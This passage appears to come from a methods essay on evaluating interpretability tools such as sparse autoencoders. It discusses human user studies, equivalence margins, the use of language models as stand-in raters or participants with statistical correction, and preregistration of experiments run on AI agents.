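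Smaller units would make such experiments cheaper. Individuals could audit alone, as in the audit example, or each team could audit several models, some with the tool and some without. Researchers can also replace the auditors with AI agents, as in *Would this change your answer?*, where three tools, including SAEs, did not help the agents.

### From usability to learning

Researchers who build a new interface often test only whether people can use it. Kerrigan and colleagues had five PhD students each spend half an hour examining the news model with their tool for exploring SAE features, then interviewed them. Twelve computer science students judged the components and overall usability of *ConceptViz* (2025), another tool for exploring SAE features.

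Interviews like these are good for finding faults. Kerrigan and colleagues learned that people needed to see whole articles instead of snippets, and that some features had no clear meaning or didn't respond as expected to new text. But with no comparison group, the interviews can't show that the tool improves anyone's understanding. Even if all five students had succeeded at a task, the true success rate among similar people could be as low as 48%.

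The best-reported recent comparison is *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Its tool shows which words a language model rates most likely at each layer. It also lets people copy part of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another and see whether the output changes. For example, copying the right part from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum makes the model complete the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

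Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people without an AI background to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows how the parts of a language model fit together. Participants then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text. After exclusions, the 32 people who used PatchLens answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and the 29 who used Transformer Explainer answered 8.66.

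| Analysis | Difference in correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without a question that used a term taught only by Transformer Explainer | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Adjusted for two differences between the groups at the start | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With six excluded people restored | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

The minimum detectable effect was 2.20 questions, and Lincroft and colleagues claim neither that one tool is better nor that the two are equivalent. In the table, restoring six excluded people, most of whom had retaken the screening survey until they qualified or had received both tools, cuts the estimate by more than half, which illustrates why it is helpful to report alternative analyses.

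If one question is the smallest difference that matters, the data rule out a worthwhile advantage for PatchLens on this test, because the 90% interval runs from about −2.5 to 0.1. This holds even if the six people are restored, which raises the upper end to about 0.7. The data don't settle whether people learn this material less well with PatchLens than with its rival. Showing that the two tools are equivalent within one question would take about 160 people per group, if people truly learn equally well with both.

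The test covered only material that either tool could teach, so it didn't measure PatchLens's main use, investigating a particular prompt. The sample was small but still large enough to show a very large difference in whether people wrote their own prompts. Among PatchLens users, 21 of 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users, a gap of 62 percentage points (95% interval about 44 to 80). Part of the gap may come from the tools' design, because PatchLens does nothing until someone enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running.

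PatchLens users also found their tool less mentally demanding than the other group found theirs (p = .009). The other three measures of user experience did not differ clearly. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30), although they had answered fewer of the questions correctly (57%, compared with 67%). If Lincroft and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have found a small difference in favour of PatchLens.

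## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Researchers can now ask a language model to rate explanations or play the part of a participant instead of recruiting people. This makes very large samples affordable, which nearly eliminates random error but does not reduce any consistent difference between how models and people respond.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose the audit tool truly adds 2 points to people's scores but 6 points to the scores of simulated participants, perhaps because a model never skims the tool's output. With a standard deviation of 20 points, typical results would be:

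| Participants | Number per group | Estimated benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 2 | −5.9 to 9.9 |
| People | 200 | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Simulated | 10,000 | 6 | 5.4 to 6.6 |

The simulated study appears to show a benefit above the 5-point margin, but its interval excludes the true value. Adding simulated participants would only narrow the interval around 6. That estimate is 4 points from the true value, and 4 points is also the standard error of a study with 50 people per group. Even an unlimited simulated sample is therefore no more accurate than that small study, and unlike the small study's interval, its interval doesn't reflect the likely size of the error.

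*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of those human results were probably false negatives, but a method that so often finds effects where human studies found none is a poor way to test whether a tool makes no difference.

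Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which inflates standardised effects. If the simulated scores had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 20, a 4-point benefit would give d = 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Even a model that labels most items correctly can bias a study's results. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researchers are comparing. For example, an AI judge that overrates reports containing technical vocabulary would favor people who had the interpretability tool if the tool led them to use more of that vocabulary in their audit reports.

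Simulation can still be useful for exploratory work. A simulated pilot can reveal confusing instructions or help researchers choose between designs before they recruit anyone.

### How well have researchers checked the stand-ins?

SAE researchers rely heavily on AI raters because nobody can read millions of features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, trained SAEs with an extra penalty for spreading one concept over several features. To check that the features were still understandable, they had one language model describe each feature and another, GPT-5-mini, use the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. The average accuracy was 0.924 with the penalty and 0.921 without it.

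Three people repeated the process on 30 features, each making 450 predictions. Their predictions matched the AI judge's 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between human and AI scores averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model is a suitable proxy for human evaluators.

The check is too small to provide much evidence. If the correlation was calculated across the 30 features, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. The 97.3% agreement is also hard to interpret, because two raters who usually answer "no" will often agree even if neither understands the feature.

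A comparison of two SAEs requires the AI judge to treat both alike. If half of the 30 features came from each SAE and all disagreements were independent, the human check could measure bias toward either SAE only to within about ±0.018, nearly six times the difference between the two SAEs' scores. Jin and colleagues also found that a second AI judge, GPT-5, gave similar scores, but two related models may make the same mistakes.

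Simpler models can also stand in for human participants. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline, XAIsim2real, in which the simulated user is a decision tree two levels deep. The tree learns a task from ten examples that include explanations, then answers new questions. Varying the explanations shows which properties help. Explanations that closely matched the model being explained helped simulated users spot a forbidden feature, and explanations that stayed stable across similar inputs helped them predict the effect of a change.

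They then tested four of the 18 simulated set-ups on people. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation, and 7 of these were significant among the 156 people who passed the comprehension checks. No significant difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The other ten predictions may still be right, because with a median of 10 people per condition, the study had 80% power only for differences of about d = 1.3 or larger, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

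Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences were significant. Selecting people by their scores makes each group artificially uniform, which produces more false positives, so this result is less convincing than it looks. Nofshin and colleagues also tested people only where the simulation predicted a difference, so we don't know how often it misses one. They recommend the pipeline for choosing which explanations to test on people, and the evidence supports that modest use.

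In one demonstration of their framework for valuing explanations, Guo and colleagues used simulated decisions with no human comparison. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the auditor. It read a prompt and one small model's continuation, with or without descriptions of the most important SAE features, and judged whether that model was toxic.

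One or two features didn't improve Qwen3-14B's accuracy. Three features added 2 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 3), four added 3 (2 to 4), and five added 4 (3 to 5). These intervals are narrow, but they describe how the model responds to one pair of prompts. The model also wrote the feature descriptions, so they may have suited it better than they would suit a person.

The prompts also differed in the role they gave the model, since only the version with features told it that it was a security analyst. This probably doesn't explain the gains, because the single-feature version had the same instruction and showed no gain, but a control prompt with the role and no features would have settled whether it did.

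### Scores that don't require reading the explanation

A language model that agrees with human participants can still be scored on a badly built test. In October 2026, Chen examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features (*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, 2026). In these tests, a language model reads a feature's explanation and a short text with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the explanation.

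The website cuts each positive example around the word that activates the feature most, so that word is nearly always in the middle. In the negative examples, the middle word is almost never marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked, without reading the explanation or the text, therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9% across 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

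The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code and had to infer which version of the code it had used. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0%. A second rule, which counts the marks regardless of their position, scored 96.9%.

This shows that a scorer could earn a high score through a shortcut, not that the language models did. In the few items where the middle-word rule gave the wrong answer (16 for each model), the models rarely followed it. A scorer trained on such data is more worrying, because a small one that Chen trained without explanations reached 83% of the score of the same design trained with them.

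To check whether a language model scorer uses the explanations it is given, researchers can report the score of the best rule that ignores them, and rerun the scorer with explanations shuffled between features. On texts cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions of feature activity correlated with the true values at 0.331 when it read the right explanations and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. That gap is good evidence that the model used the explanations.

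### Correcting AI judgments with a smaller human sample

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for studies that test a hypothesis about people. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI judgments with a smaller human sample that measures and removes their bias. To estimate an average human rating, researchers would:

1. Have the AI rate every item.
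2. Choose n items at random and have people rate those too, leaving N items with only an AI rating.
3. Subtract the AI rating from the human rating for each of the n items, and average these gaps.
4. Add the average gap to the average AI rating of the other N items.

In symbols, where Y is a human rating and f is the AI's rating,

corrected mean = (average of f over the N items) + (average of Y − f over the n items)

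standard error = √(variance of f / N + variance of (Y − f) / n)

The correction removes the bias on average, however large it is, because the same random process chose which items people rated. Using the human ratings alone gives a standard error of √(variance of Y / n). The corrected interval is therefore narrower when

variance of (Y − f) / n + variance of f / N < variance of Y / n

With a very large N, this means the gap between human and AI ratings must vary less than the human ratings do. An AI that rates everything 30 points too high does no harm, since the correction subtracts the 30 points, but one that rates some items 30 points too high and others 30 points too low is nearly useless. If human and AI ratings have the same spread, they must correlate at more than about 0.5.

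Suppose researchers want to know how clear people find 5,200 feature descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI rates all of them, and people rate a random 200, one person per description. On those 200, the human average is 61 and the AI average is 69, so the AI rates them 8 points higher than people do. The AI's average on the other 5,000 is 70, so the corrected estimate of the human average is 70 − 8 = 62.

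Human and AI ratings each have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the gaps between them have a standard deviation of 12 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. The standard error is √(400/5,000 + 144/200) ≈ 0.89.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 AI ratings alone | 70 | 69.4 to 70.6 |
| 200 human ratings alone | 61 | 58.2 to 63.8 |
| Both, with the correction | 62 | 60.2 to 63.8 |

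The corrected interval is as narrow as one from 500 human ratings. If the correlation were only 0.4, however, it would extend 3.1 points on either side, compared with 2.8 points from human ratings alone.

A refined version avoids this by giving the AI ratings less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and unlimited AI ratings, n human ratings are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI ratings. At a correlation of 0.74, as in the SAE check, each human rating counts as about 2.2. If the true correlation is between 0.52 and 0.87, each counts as between 1.4 and 4.1.

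Simulated participants are likely to improve precision much less than AI raters do, because the gain depends on how well the model predicts each person's result, and people differ in ways that a short profile doesn't capture. If the correlation between predicted and actual results were 0.3, 100 people would give about as much precision as 110 people without the predictions. Hullman and colleagues also expect modest gains where behaviour varies a lot.

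To compare two tools, researchers need a sample of human ratings for each, because the language model may be biased in favour of one. The raters must also represent the people the claim is about. If three experts supply all 200 ratings, the correction for the model's bias is still uncertain because it relies on only three people.

Human answers are the right standard for how clear people find a description, but they may be wrong about what a model is doing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations of model components with those published by human experts. The experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. Changing the agent's explanation to match the published one could therefore have made it less accurate. Agreement with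 the experts can also be misleading, because the language model behind the agent seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses.

### When an AI agent is the real user

AI agents increasingly do research and auditing work. If a developer plans to give a tool to an agent, testing the tool on that agent is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation rather than a simulation, because the intended user is doing the intended task.

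*Would this change your answer?* measures tools by how much they improve an agent's predictions of another model's behaviour. It starts with behaviour that arose naturally. For example, one model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers have already run the edit, so they know the right answer.

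Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity: SAEs, a tool that describes the activity in ordinary English, and a model trained to answer questions about it. Across two target models and agents from three model families, agents did no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The tools changed the agents' answers, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. Their output usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. The tool that writes ordinary English produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

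A claim that a tool does not improve performance needs a confidence interval and an equivalence margin whether the participants are agents or people, but a narrow interval is easier to get with agents. Suppose an agent judges 1,000 unrelated edits with and without a tool, and the tool changes whether the agent is right on 20% of them, equally often for better and for worse. The 90% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy is then about ±2.3 percentage points, well within an equivalence margin of ±5 points. This calculation assumes that the edits are unrelated. *Would this change your answer?* uses up to four edits from each investigation, so an analysis should account for the similarity between them.

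Running one agent 1,000 times gives repeated measurements of a single auditor, not a sample of 1,000 auditors. Results from three model families generalize to other agents as poorly as results from three fraud analysts generalize to other analysts. A developer who uses one particular agent can treat it as fixed, but should repeat the test after switching to a new version.

A result for agents doesn't carry over to people in either direction. An agent can read thousands of feature descriptions that would exhaust a person, while a person may need a summary that tells an agent nothing new. The people or agents in the experiment have to match the claim:

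| Claim | Who has to take part | What AI stand-ins can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool helps people find flaws | People | Score the reports, with a human-scored sample in each condition |
| People find the features meaningful | People | Rate extra features, with the same kind of correction |
| The tool helps a particular agent find flaws | That agent | Nothing, because the agent is the user |
| The tool helps people supervise an auditing agent | People working with the agent | Help to pilot the task |

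### Preregistering experiments that cost almost nothing

Some researchers see no point in preregistering experiments on AI agents because they are so cheap and quick to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, quotes Horton and colleagues, who write that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Publishing the code might seem enough, since anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment.

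Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can try, but using agents removes that limit. Researchers can change the model, the prompt wording, the settings or the rule for discarding bad answers until a version works. The published code reproduces the final version but doesn't show the ones they abandoned.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have reported consistent anchoring in three models by choosing the right versions.

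A more serious objection is that researchers could search first and then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro's template calls for them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, along with the exact model version, the full prompt and the rules for excluding answers. Even if they do so honestly, a preregistered rerun can reproduce a lucky result, because an agent that sees the same items again will often give much the same answers. Human studies mostly avoid this problem because repeating an experiment brings in new people and therefore new chance errors.

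Critics also say that any single preregistered version is arbitrary. Researchers can instead preregister a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results, and report every result. At $1 each, even 2,430 versions would cost less than many human studies.

As with human studies, preregistration matters most when a decision depends on the result, such as whether to have an agent audit models with the tool. The plan should then reserve a set of flawed models that nobody used while developing the prompts, since new test cases are the closest equivalent to recruiting new participants.
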